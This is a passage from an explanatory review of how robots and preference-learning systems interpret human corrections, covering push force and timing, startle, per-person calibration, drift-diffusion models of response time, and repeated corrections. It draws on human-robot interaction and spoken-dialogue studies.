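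The times do not depend on these labels. But their averages don't compare reactions to identical mistakes, because on either reading, needless corrections made up a larger share of the corrections to the better robot. The statistical tests also treated each of the 1,950 corrections as independent, although one person could make dozens of them.

The same experiment tested whether people who put more effort into a correction also make it more precise, as many learning methods assume. The researchers measured effort as the total torque over the correction, and precision as how close the gripper ended to the right position and angle. The correlation was positive in all six groups but weak, ranging from 0.01 to 0.18. Even at 0.18, effort accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how corrections rank on precision. Only two of the six correlations were statistically significant, both for the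 worse robot.

So working harder barely made corrections more precise. The researchers did not compare effort with how much people minded the mistake. Their robot arm used admittance control, which moves the arm along with a push instead of pulling it back. A harder push mainly moves such an arm faster, so the 300-newton-per-metre calculation doesn't apply, but differences in speed still affect the measured force.

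Outside the laboratory, delays can be much longer. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) found that people reacted to almost 98% of a robot's errors, after an average of 18.8 seconds (standard deviation 36.6). The large standard deviation suggests that many reactions were fairly quick and a few took minutes. The reactions included talking about the error and helping the robot as well as physical contact, so the delays are not directly comparable with the two to four seconds in the Penn State study. But they do show that a robot can't rely on a delay measured in a different setting.

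### Sudden pushes

A sudden shove seems like a better sign of alarm than a slow push of the same force, but there is little direct evidence about how abruptly people correct robots. Pang and colleagues averaged the force over each interaction, and those averages don't show how quickly it rose. The Yale researchers recorded torque ten times a second and then smoothed it, so a jab lasting a tenth of a second would barely appear in their data.

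People respond faster and harder to stronger stimuli even when they aren't judging them, which is some reason for caution in inferring disapproval from the force and speed of a correction. In *Electrophysiological Correlates of Changes in Reaction Time Based on Stimulus Intensity*, people pressed a button in response to a signal. Their muscles became active after 170 milliseconds when the signal was strong and 193 when it was weak, and the weak signal produced only 81% as much muscle activity. *StartReact effects in first dorsal interosseous muscle* describes a continuum of this kind across the senses, with very intense stimuli at the top. These can trigger a startle reflex and speed up a movement the person has already prepared. Someone with a hand ready beside a robot arm may therefore shove it faster and harder when it makes a loud bang than when it makes the same mistake quietly.

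Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, studied startle around a robot directly. They had 29 people do a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. Occasionally the arm approached at 0.25 to 1 metre per second and stopped up to 25 centimetres from the tablet. Two observers checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinks, jerking shoulders and freezing. These signs were significantly more common on the first approach, which nobody expected, than on later ones.

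The arm's speed and distance also affected how often people startled. In a follow-up with 11 people, Kirschner and colleagues slowed the arm as it came closer, aiming to startle people on no more than 15% of approaches. By their own account, they met this target at five of the six distances. At the closest, about 4 centimetres from people's fingertips, the observers saw signs of startle in 25% to 50% of cases.

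These results concern flinches and facial expressions, and Kirschner and colleagues did not measure how hard a startled person pushes. The results still suggest that a robot should learn cautiously from the first push after an unexpected movement. It shouldn't ignore the push, because a robot that moves fast and close to someone is also more dangerous, and the person may both flinch and strongly disapprove.

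A sudden contact may also be an accident. Engineers have several ways of telling accidents from deliberate contact, because the robot should react differently to each:

- *Multimodal Contact Detection using Auditory and Force Features for Reliable Object Placing* (2020) describes a system that filters forces by frequency. Collisions produce more rapid changes in force than deliberate pushes do.
- *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) describes one that combines a force sensor with the currents in the robot's motors. The robot can stop after an accidental collision and yield to a deliberate push.
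- *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) trains a recurrent neural network, a kind that handles sequences, to make the distinction from torque at the joints. The robot moves away after an accident and yields to a deliberate push.

These methods address safety, and using them to decide which contacts a robot should learn from would be risky. An alarmed person may shove the arm as abruptly as someone who bumps into it, so a robot that treats every abrupt contact as an accident may discard the strongest objections it receives. The person's next movement could help distinguish the two, since someone who bumped into the arm will probably move away, while someone who shoved it may keep a hand on it. A robot could stop at once and wait a moment before deciding whether the contact was a correction.

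There is some evidence that people associate forceful touch with anger. Andreasson, Alenljung and colleagues (2017), in *Affective Touch in Human–Robot Interaction*, asked 64 people to convey eight emotions to a small humanoid robot by touching it. The researchers used video to rate the intensity of each touch by how much the robot moved. They rated most touches as medium, but usually rated touches conveying anger as high, along with men's touches conveying disgust. People touched the robot for less time when conveying anger or disgust than when conveying love or sadness.

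Andreasson and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish anger and disgust from love and sadness, using the intensity and duration of the touch and the number of places touched. It was right 83% of the time for women and 77% for men. These figures come from the best of 25 ways of dividing the data into training and test sets, so the classifier would probably do worse with new people. The participants were acting out emotions on request. The study shows that people share an idea of what an angry touch is like, but someone annoyed by a robot that carries a mug too high may not touch it that way.

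### Strength, fatigue and habit

Little of this research addresses how bodily strength affects corrections. The clearest evidence of how much people differ comes from a simpler task. Plewan and Rinkenauer (2016), in *Fast and Forceful*, had people press a force-sensitive key as soon as a ball appeared in virtual reality. Participants pressed faster and harder when the ball was closer, which Plewan and Rinkenauer attribute to nearby objects seeming more urgent. But the difference in force was only about 0.1 newtons, while the standard deviation between people was more than 3 newtons. If a robot compared presses from different people, the differences in force would mostly reflect how hard each person tends to press rather than how close the ball was.

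The effects of distance on speed and on force were also uncorrelated across people, so those who sped up most for close balls were not reliably the ones who pressed harder. A learner therefore shouldn't treat the speed and force of a push as two measurements of the same thing, or assume that a slow push is gentle.

How hard someone presses can also change within an hour. In the first of two experiments, the average force differed by about 1.1 newtons between blocks of trials, roughly ten times the effect of distance. The difference varied between people and was not statistically significant. Plewan and Rinkenauer think it arose because the key didn't move or click, so people had little sense of how hard they were pressing. They recommend first measuring each person's maximum force and expressing every press as a fraction of it.

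Andreasson and colleagues found no significant difference in intensity between men and women, but their scale had only three levels for people who touched the robot, so it would have missed all but large differences in strength.

The evidence on fatigue is thinner still. In the experiment by West and colleagues, people's force errors rose from 3.1 to 3.9 newtons between the last two blocks. The researchers think mental or physical tiredness was probably the cause, but they did not measure it, and the last block also removed the display that showed people their force. Tired people may push less hard or less accurately while minding a mistake just as much, or more if it means another correction.

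### Calibrating to the person and the device

A designer can remove some of these influences by calibrating the robot. Mechanics is the easiest to remove, because the robot can calculate how much its own stiffness and damping resist a push. Suppose the stiffness is 300 newtons per metre, the damping is 50 newtons for each metre per second, and a person moves the arm 5 centimetres off its path. If we ignore the force needed to accelerate the arm, this takes up to 15 + 5 = 20 newtons at an unhurried 0.1 metres per second, and up to 15 + 20 = 35 newtons at 0.4 metres per second. The robot can subtract the 20 newtons that an unhurried correction of that size would need, which leaves 15 newtons for the faster push and none for the slower one.

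The force that remains after subtracting the mechanical part mostly measures speed. Once the arm is still, the person's push balances the spring, so a steady hold shows only how far the person moved the arm. The subtraction keeps the robot from mistaking a stiff joint or a large displacement for strong disapproval, but the robot could still mistake hurry or surprise for it.

Next, the robot can compare a person with their own baseline. Suppose two people each push with 15 newtons, making the same correction on the same arm. One usually pushes with 5 newtons in that situation and the other with 15. Force can't be negative and tends to vary in proportion to its size, so it makes sense to compare logarithms:

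score = (ln(force) − ln(usual force)) / spread

Here the spread is the standard deviation of the person's log-force across pushes. If it is 0.5 for both people, the first person's push is (ln 15 − ln 5) / 0.5 = 2.2 standard deviations above their normal, which is unusual enough to deserve attention. The second person gets 0, because 15 newtons is an ordinary push for them.

With a spread of 0.5, about two thirds of the first person's pushes lie between 3.0 and 8.2 newtons. West and colleagues found errors of a similar size when people were trying to hold their force constant.

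A few pushes give only a rough estimate of a person's baseline. After five earlier pushes, the standard error of the first person's average log-force is 0.5 / √5, or 0.22. This gives the score a standard error of about 0.45 and a rough 95% range of 1.3 to 3.1. The baseline also becomes outdated if the person tires or drifts, which is a reason to give recent pushes more weight. Andreasson and colleagues conclude that people differ so much that a robot would have to recalibrate for each person. Pang and colleagues expect the right settings to differ between places such as homes and factories.

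Calibration also removes differences in how much people disapprove overall. The second person may usually push with 15 newtons because they are strong, or because they strongly dislike nearly everything this robot does. Their baseline is the same in both cases, so we can't use the score to tell which of two people minds more. Asking people to push when nothing is wrong would give a baseline less affected by their opinion of the robot, although they may push differently when asked.

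Finally, the calibration data should include faultless runs. Suppose a person pushes with more than 15 newtons on 30% of unsafe runs and 20% of faultless ones. A push that hard then multiplies the odds that the run was unsafe rather than faultless by only 30/20, or 1.5. A designer who recorded only unsafe runs wouldn't know how often the person pushes that hard when nothing is wrong. The robot can't identify the faultless runs, since it presumably rated all its plans as good, so the designer has to program them deliberately or have somebody judge the runs afterwards.

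The same approach works for timing. A robot can compare how soon a person steps in with that person's usual delay for similar mistakes, and include the false alarms. The Yale results suggest that it should also start a new baseline when its success rate changes, because people may correct an improved robot sooner without minding its mistakes any more than before.

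## How decision speed measures strength of preference

A robot that compares a person's delay with their usual delay relies on a link between speed and strength of feeling. The best evidence for that link comes from experiments in which people choose between two options on a screen. They tend to answer quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally. Psychologists have a mathematical model of why this happens.

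### Evidence building up to a boundary

The drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff proposed in 1978, describes a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence. Suppose someone sees two paths for the mug, one low and one high, and has to pick one. The tally starts at zero, rises when the evidence favours the low path and falls when it favours the high one:

tally after t seconds = mu × t + noise

The person picks the low path if the tally reaches +a and the high path if it reaches −a. The drift, mu, is the difference in reward between the two paths, so the tally reaches a boundary sooner when the preference is strong. The noise is a random walk whose variance grows by 1 every second, and it sometimes takes the tally to the wrong boundary. The distance to the boundary, a, represents caution. A cautious person needs more evidence, so they answer more slowly but more consistently.

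Two formulas follow:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × mu))

mean decision time = (a / mu) × tanh(a × mu)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first formula is the noisily rational model with beta equal to 2a, so the drift-diffusion model makes the same predictions about choices and adds one about time. If we score each choice of the better option as +1 and each choice of the other as −1, the mean choice is tanh(a × mu), and

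mean choice / mean decision time = mu / a

The table shows what happens when a is 1.

| Drift | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time (seconds) | Information in a choice alone | Information in a timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

When the drift rises from 2 to 3, the choices hardly change, but the mean decision time falls by almost a third. The last two columns show how much a learner that already knows *a* can infer about the drift from one answer. They follow an analysis by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*. At a drift of 3, a timed choice gives about as much information as 34 untimed ones. At 0.5, it gives only as much as 1.2, because people with weak preferences choose inconsistently, and that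 inconsistency already shows how weak their preferences are.

Decision time also helps with the scale problem. The two people described earlier each push the mug down on 88 of every 100 high passes, one with a beta of 1 and a difference of 2, the other with a beta of 2 and a difference of 1. Their choices are indistinguishable, but under this model the first has an a of 0.5 and should take 0.19 seconds to decide on average, while the second has an a of 1 and should take 0.76. A learner can get a × mu from the choices and mu / a from the ratio above, and then work out mu and a separately.

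This solution depends on fixing the noise at 1 for everyone. Someone with twice the noise, twice the drift and boundaries twice as far away would make the same choices in the same times. The drift therefore measures a reward difference in units of the person's own noise. It can show that someone minds height more than tilt, but comparing two people requires assuming that their thinking is equally noisy.

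### Whether people decide this way

Wang and Zaman (2016), in *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data*, timed 42 supervised students and 164 unsupervised online workers as they chose between pairs of mathematicians, films, composers and other items. Students took about 2 seconds to choose between Gauss and l'Hôpital, and 89% picked Gauss. They took 4.5 seconds to choose between *Titanic* and *The Godfather*, and split 59 to 41. Across all pairs, the more evenly people split, the longer they took on average. The paper's text gives this correlation as 0.84 for students and 0.55 for online workers, but a table gives 0.74 and 0.35. The pattern is clear among students with either figure.

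Those are averages over many people, but *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) looks within individuals. It uses each person's choices to estimate the point at which they would be indifferent between a benefit to themselves and one to somebody else. People took longest to decide when a choice was near that point. They were also slower in the experiment's treatment group, which is a reason to compare speeds only between answers given under the same conditions.

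### Learning from timed answers

Li and colleagues start with the example of an online shop where a customer skips nearly every product. The skips all look the same, but a quick skip suggests strong dislike and a slow one suggests that the customer was tempted. Their system tries to find a person's favorite option within a limited amount of that person's time, which is a bandit problem. It asks a series of either-or questions, divides the mean choice by the mean time for each question, and fits the weights theta to these ratios by ordinary linear regression. It then discards the options that look worst and asks about the rest. The regression gives only theta / a, but that is enough to rank the options.

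The researchers tested the system on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated new answers from the fitted models. In all three datasets, the system picked the wrong option less often when it used response times as well as choices. However, the times it learned from were simulated using the same model that the method assumes. An alternative strategy did worse. It asked mostly about close pairs, where choices without response times are most informative. People take longer over close pairs, and the system doesn't know in advance which pairs are close.

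Dividing one average by another requires asking the same question several times. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, avoid this with a training penalty for each single answer:

time × g² / 2 − choice × g

where g is the learner's current prediction of mu / a for that pair. The average penalty is smallest when g equals the mean choice divided by the mean time, and similar pairs can share what the learner finds out. The result still holds if the tally starts at a random point on each question instead of at zero, as long as those starting points average zero.

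One test used decision times from a hundred people, who had each made about 141 choices between some money now and ten dollars later. For each person, the method learned from the first 100 choices and predicted the rest. It was wrong 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a version that ignored decision time, a difference of about one error in every 80 choices. Including decision time also made almost 90% of the people appear more patient.

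About 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the model's prediction. This fit is worse than it looks, because only about 80% would have done so if people followed the model. Real times varied less than the model predicted, perhaps because part of each one was a fairly constant period of reading and clicking.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with a different difficulty. A learner that sees each pair only once has to estimate the mean time for that pair from similar ones, and any error carries over into the reward. Suppose that a is 1 and the true drift is 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time 0.482. A learner that wrongly estimates the mean time as 0.6 would conclude that the drift is 0.964 / 0.6, or 1.61. Their penalty adds a correction based on a rough first guess at the drift:

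(choice − (time − estimated time) × first guess − drift × estimated time)²

With a first guess of 1.8, the learner now arrives at 1.96. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two earlier errors, so it is small when both are moderate. Sawarni and colleagues also proved that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the error of choice-only learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially.

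All their experiments used simulated decision times. The largest used about 500,000 images from a real dataset of people's preferences, but an existing scoring model supplied the "true" rewards, and the drift-diffusion model then generated both the choices and the times. The results show that the correction works when the drift-diffusion model is right, but they are little evidence of how well it would work with people.

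### Learning from many people at once

Companies that train language models usually pool the judgments of many anonymous people. Suppose 75% of them slightly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.5, and the other 25% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 3 in the other direction. If a is 1 for everyone, A wins 55% of the comparisons, although the average drift favours B by 0.375. Dividing the overall mean choice by the overall mean time doesn't help, because the result also favours A.

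Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a way to weight each answer, using only its response time, so that the weighted choices average out to the true mean drift. When a is 1, an answer after 0.2 seconds gets a weight of 4, one after 0.5 seconds gets 1, and one after a full second gets about 0.16. The few people who feel strongly answer quickly, so their answers count for more. The method doesn't require anyone to give their name or answer twice, and it estimates a from how rare the very shortest response times are in the same data.

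In simulations, learning from choices alone stopped improving at a fixed level of error, while the timed method kept getting closer to the right answer. Echenique and colleagues then used 13,793 real choices and decision times from 98 people in the same money-now-or-later experiment. They compared the direction of each method's estimated weights with the average of estimates made separately for each person. With 5,000 answers, the timed method came within about 4 degrees of that average and learning from choices alone came within about 6 or 7, so ignoring time did little harm here. The timed method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

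A system may instead need to adapt to one new person from a handful of answers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer that decodes choices linearly can go wrong on new kinds of people if it is given only choices, however many examples it is given. This doesn't show that choices are insufficient for every learner. Giving the network each choice divided by the time it took removes the problem, provided that several people with the same preferences answer each question and the system averages over them.

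This raised a small language model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 69% to 88% with simulated times, but lowered it slightly on familiar ones. Sun and colleagues also used real response times from 42 people choosing between gambles over snacks. After 16 example choices, accuracy on unfamiliar people was 70.5% with time and 63.1% without. After four, it was 60.5% with time and 58.1% without. This is some of the better evidence that real response times can help, although it comes from one small dataset.

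### Ranking times instead of measuring them

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes much less about how people decide. It requires only that, among comparable answers, a quicker one usually shows a stronger preference. The method groups answers presumed comparable, such as those from one person, and sorts each group from fastest to slowest. It then learns rewards that make this order probable.

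Suppose one person gives three answers, after 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. Let s1, s2 and s3 be the learned differences in reward between the option they chose and the one they rejected. The probability of the order is

exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2) + exp(s3) + 1)

× exp(s2) / (exp(s2) + exp(s3) + 1)

× exp(s3) / (exp(s3) + 1)

The 1 in each line stands for an imaginary tied comparison that always comes last, which pushes the learned differences above zero. The probability is 0.16 if the differences are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, and 0.04 if their order is reversed. With a single answer in the group, only the last line remains, which is the noisily rational model again. The calculation doesn't use the exact times, so the result is the same if a person takes twice as long over everything.

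Kaufmann and colleagues simulated groups with very different overall speeds. ResponseRank matched the accuracy of choice-only learning with 61% to 83% of the data. They also measured how well the size of the learned differences matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. ResponseRank raised this score from 0.50 to 0.56 when the drift-diffusion model generated the times, and from 0.53 to 0.68 when the times came from a less noisy link between strength and time. A version that ranked everyone's answers together instead of within groups scored 0.33 and 0.38, worse than ignoring time, although the paper's text describes it as slightly better than the baseline.

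The method failed with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset that records how long 227 people spent on each comparison of answers from language models. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the comparisons by person and by length of text, and ranked them only in pairs to limit the effect of noise, but time was still not a useful guide to strength of preference. When they instead ranked comparisons by how far four annotators agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points over learning from choices alone. The ranking method therefore works on real data, and the problem was with the times. The researchers suspect this is because the recorded times also included rating the strength of the preference, judging several qualities and writing justifications.

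### What else takes time

Even a clean recording includes time spent perceiving the options and moving a hand. If this extra time is constant, it compresses the estimates but keeps them in order. For example, if a is 1 and the extra time is half a second, drifts of 2 and 3 are estimated as 0.98 and 1.20. Li and colleagues found in their simulations that leaving the extra time in made little difference to which option the system picked.

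Non-decision time varies when people have to read. If the pair with a drift of 3 has longer text and adds a full second instead of half a second, its drift looks like 0.75, and the order of the pairs reverses. Sawarni and colleagues note that this time may depend on the text in language tasks. Comparing two long answers may take a minute, with only a small part of it spent deciding.

Caution can also change from one question to the next. Someone might set their boundaries at 1 for a trivial choice with a drift of 2, and at 2 for an important one with a drift of 3. They would take 0.48 seconds over the first choice and 0.67 seconds over the second, so a learner that assumed constant caution would wrongly infer that the first preference was stronger. This matters for disapproval because people may take more care when more is at stake.

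Careless people also answer quickly, so a fast answer doesn't always indicate a strong preference. The online workers in Wang and Zaman's study answered in 2.11 seconds on average, compared with 3.18 for the students, and chose the less popular item 30% of the time, compared with 21%. In the drift-diffusion model, they look like people whose boundaries are close together. Averaging over many answers helps somewhat, because random choices cancel out. But the 2026 method from Echenique and colleagues gives very large weights to quick answers. When a is 1, an accidental click after 0.05 seconds would get a weight of 19. Wang and Zaman instead estimate how engaged each person is, and separate the time needed to recognise the items from the time needed to decide.

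People who decide slowly aren't necessarily careful, though. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), people with longer average decision times chose less consistently (the correlation between time and inconsistency was 0.41). If they had differed only in caution, the slower ones would have been more consistent. The paper suggests that they may have been prone to second thoughts or may have had no stable preference. A learner therefore can't infer from one person's slower answers whether that person is more careful, more torn or just slower at reading than another.

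### From choosing to stepping in

All these methods time people who know that they are making a choice. The clock starts when two options appear, and it stops when the person picks one. Someone watching a robot carry a mug has no such starting moment. They may be looking elsewhere when it begins to rise, and the robot records only when they push:

delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to reach the arm

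Suppose one person is already watching, minds the high mug slightly and decides in 0.9 seconds. Another minds a great deal and decides in 0.3 seconds, but first spends 2 seconds looking at their phone. If both reach equally fast, the person who minds more pushes 1.4 seconds later. The Yale experiments suggest that people may also decide early and then wait for a convenient moment to act, which adds a delay unrelated to decision speed.

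There is also only one recorded answer. In an experiment, a person who prefers the high path says so, and the learner needs those answers to calculate the mean choice. Someone who decides that the mug is fine does nothing, and so does someone who is still deciding or hasn't looked. If we ignore the "carry on" boundary and suppose that the person acts whenever the tally reaches +a, the mean decision time is simply

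a / mu

This is the same ambiguity as with an intervention threshold, since a quick stop can mean strong disapproval or little caution.

In principle, a robot could estimate both mu and a by watching many stops. With one boundary, the mean decision time divided by its variance equals mu². If decisions take 1 second on average with a variance of 0.25, then mu is 2 and a is 2. But the time people take to notice also varies. If this adds 0.75 to the variance, and the robot subtracts the correct average noticing time but doesn't adjust the variance, it will calculate a mu of 1, half the true value. People who watch the robot less steadily will therefore seem more indifferent than they are.

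The drift is also unlikely to stay constant. Two options on a screen don't change while somebody considers them, but as a mug rises, the situation gets worse by the second. The person's tally may stay near zero for a while and then climb steeply. The formulas above assume a constant drift, so they would average over both periods.

A robot could create a starting moment by pausing and asking whether to carry on. It could then time either answer, and the person would be paying attention when timing began. Li and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking to filter out answers from people who weren't paying attention, and a robot could also use it to start timing when the person first looks at the mug. Testing this would require a fault that begins at a known moment, a record of where people are looking, and consequences for them that vary in severity between trials. If people who have already seen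 the fault step in sooner when the consequences are worse for them, that would be some evidence that the results from choices also apply to interventions.

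## What repeated corrections mean

A person who has stepped in once often has to step in again. Suppose someone pushes the mug down, and ten seconds later pushes it down a second time. They could have any of these reasons:

- The height matters a great deal to them, so they keep trying when someone else would have given up.
- The robot did not respond to the first push, perhaps because it sprang back to its old path.
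- The first push was imprecise and left the mug still too high.
- The task needs several linked adjustments. They had to lift the mug over a laptop in between, for example, and are now bringing it back down.

A learner that just counts pushes will treat all these people as if they disapproved strongly.

### Counting one objection five times

The basic update for learning from pushes changes a weight in proportion to each push, so five equal pushes move the estimate five times as far as one. Repeated pushes also sharply raise the confidence of learners that multiply probabilities. If one push triples the odds that the person minds a lot rather than a little, five pushes multiply those odds by 3⁵, or 243.

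This would be right if each push were fresh evidence. But five pushes by one person within a minute have a lot in common, such as the person's mood, their misjudgment of where the mug should go, and the stiffness of the arm. Suppose each push gives an estimate of how much the person minds, and the errors in any two of these estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The five pushes are then worth

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 1.19

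independent ones. In this case, 80% of the variance in each error comes from causes that all the pushes share. Averaging five pushes cuts the other 20% to 4% but leaves the shared part alone, so the total falls only from 100% to 84%. Even a thousand pushes would be worth no more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the errors follow a bell curve, five equal pushes should multiply the odds by about 3.7 instead of 243.

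In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another source can fall very rapidly.

The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration, and the right value depends on why the person pushed again. If the robot did not respond to the first push, the second mostly repeats it, and the correlation may be close to 1. Pushes on five different days would be closer to independent.

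### Scoring a whole sequence

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* considers corrections that depend on one another. Two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. A person wants the bag on a dry part, without stretching or squeezing it, but can only push one arm at a time. The first push distorts the bag, and pushing the other arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation will infer that the person doesn't mind a distorted bag.

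In the method that Li, Canberk and colleagues propose, each push bends the path that the previous push left. The robot then scores the whole sequence of K pushes under each candidate theta:

score = sum over pushes i of [d^(K − i) × theta · Phi(path after push i)] − lambda × (sum of squared forces)

The factor d gives earlier paths less weight than the latest one. They still get some weight because people don't want to crush the groceries while trying to save them. The penalty for effort reflects the assumption that people avoid unnecessary pushes.

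The model of the person is again noisily rational, so the probability of a sequence is proportional to exp(score). An exact probability would require a total over every possible sequence. Li, Canberk and colleagues replace that total with its largest term, using what mathematicians call Laplace's method:

P(sequence given theta) ≈ exp(score − best score)

The best score is the highest that any K pushes could have earned under a candidate theta. That theta is plausible if the person's pushes were close to the best that someone with those weights could have made.

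For example, suppose that getting the bag to the dry side is worth 6, each push costs 1 in effort, and d is 1. A distorted bag costs a careful person 2 and a careless person nothing. The scores over two steps are:

| Pushes | Careful person | Careless person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arm | 0 | 0 |
| First arm only | 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 | 6 + 6 − 1 = 11 |
| First arm, then second | 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 | 6 + 6 − 2 = 10 |

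If the person pushes both arms, they have made the best choice for a careful person, but one that falls 1 short of the best for a careless person. The relative probabilities are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so a robot that started out undecided is now 73% sure the person is careful. After the first push alone, the robot would have learned nothing about the bag, since either person would have made that push. With the basic update, it would already have inferred that the person liked the bag distorted.

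This approximation also keeps the information about effort that the basic update loses, so a soft push counts as evidence against a large weight.

Finding the best score is slow because a computer has to choose both when to push and how hard. Before anyone touches the robot, Li, Canberk and colleagues pick the times at random, optimise the forces for each choice, and store the best result for every candidate theta. During the task, the robot only has to score what the person did, but it can't choose a theta outside the prepared candidates.

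### Testing the sequence method

Li, Canberk and colleagues tested their method against one that treated each push as independent and one that compared only the final path with the original. In a first experiment, 15 people used arrow keys to correct simulated robots in a web browser. With a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence of corrections. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the final path was much less informative, because people could correct only one robot at a time and could not fix everything.

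Nine people then corrected two real arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robots had to work out which of three reward functions the person had been told to follow:

| Method | Correct reward function |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82.22% |
| Final path only | 53.33% |
| Independent pushes | 31.11% |

Treating the pushes as independent was no better than guessing, which would have been right about 33% of the time. This is good evidence that a robot can make serious mistakes by interpreting linked pushes separately. But the task suited the new method, since people had to fix one arm at a time and the experimenters told them to use as little effort as possible.

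The experiment also did not test whether more pushes mean stronger disapproval. The method compares the person's K pushes with the best K pushes, so it does not model the decision to push again. It also leaves out what the robot did between pushes. If someone makes the same push five times because the robot keeps failing to respond, the method adds up five bends and infers that they want the path five times as far away. It therefore handles linked adjustments well but can overcount repeated pushes.

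Newer research has mostly not addressed this problem. Wang and Fitzgerald turn each correction into preferences separately. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, the robot arm headed for the nearest hole after each correction, and people could correct it again. A second correction would probably have meant that the arm had misunderstood the first, but the researchers analysed only the first correction in each attempt.

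### Repeating a request to a machine

Spoken dialogue systems, which people operate by talking, provide better evidence on repetition. In *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1998), 20 people registered for conferences and rented cars through what they believed was a working system. An assistant secretly ran it, and software inserted 720 errors at random. For each error, the screen showed only question marks, a similar phrase, or something absurd, such as "Sport Coupe" in place of the name Nancy Green.

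When people repeated themselves, they paused 44% more often, their total pause time rose by 40%, and their speech took 8.5% longer. Their peak loudness rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 decibels. The absurd errors made people smile and laugh more than the other errors, yet people's speech changed by about the same amount after all three kinds. The changes seem to have depended on the system's failure to understand, not on how people felt about it.

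The software made participants repeat themselves once or twice whatever they did, but most (70%) thought they had fixed the errors by changing how they spoke. People who push a robot harder the second time may believe something similar, as one participant in the study by Bajcsy and colleagues did.

Emphasis can also show where the mistake is. When the system got one part of a phrase wrong, such as "Frill Street" for "Hill Street", people lengthened the pauses next to that part by 149% and the part itself by 18%. The rest of the phrase changed much less.

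In *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts studied 39 students using a telephone service for train times. The students' corrections were longer, higher in pitch and, unlike in the earlier experiment, clearly louder than the rest of their speech. Listeners heard exaggeratedly careful pronunciation in 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns. This may have made the corrections harder for the system to recognize, since it misheard 70% of the exaggerated corrections and 52% of the other corrections.

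As people kept trying to correct the same error, they spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch, but more softly. These trends were weak (correlations below 0.3), but a learner that used loudness to measure disapproval would still tend to infer that people minded less as their attempts kept failing. The error rate rose from 43% on the first correction to 57% on the second and 63% on the third. Some of that rise is probably a selection effect, because some requests are harder to recognise than others and people only make a third correction if the second has failed.

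The service's design strongly affected how often people had to correct it. They made 7.1 corrections per task with a version that let them lead the conversation and never confirmed what they said, but 1.3 with a version that led the conversation and confirmed each answer. The second version also made fewer errors in recognizing their speech. A learner that used the number of corrections to measure how much people cared about getting the right train would infer that users of the first version cared more than five times as much.

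People who repeat themselves do tend to be more annoyed. In *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog*, Ang, Dhillon and colleagues analysed 21,899 utterances from calls to automated travel-booking systems. A classifier given only whether an utterance was a repeat or a correction could tell annoyed or frustrated callers from the rest with 69.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A raised voice also helped to predict annoyance, but careful pronunciation did not, perhaps because callers who slow down and articulate are just trying to be understood. Even annoyed callers may be reacting to the system repeatedly mishearing them rather than showing how much the booking matters to them.

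### Frustration when nothing more is at stake

*Calling for Backup* (Parreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) reports that children grew more frustrated with a robot even though their request stayed the same. The small robot asked 59 children aged 8 to 10 to tell it when to call the researcher back into the room, and then claimed three times not to understand them. The children were mostly confused after the first failure and mostly frustrated after the third. Some spoke more slowly or in a demanding tone, and others became more polite. They also took longer to respond after each failure, as adults had in an earlier experiment, so a robot that treated quick responses as a sign of strong feeling would have misread them.

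Reactions may also reveal how many times a robot has failed. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) trained a separate model for each of 26 adults, using recordings of their faces and voices. The best models distinguished reactions to a first, second and third failure with 90% accuracy. But the researchers split each person's recording at random, so nearly identical moments could appear in both the training and test data. The models may also have detected other changes over the session, such as how the person was sitting.

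Reactions can weaken as errors are repeated. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), a robot kept putting clothes in the wrong baskets, and people usually reacted more strongly to its first error than to its last. They seemed to get used to the errors, but that doesn't mean they had come to accept them.

### Whether the first correction worked

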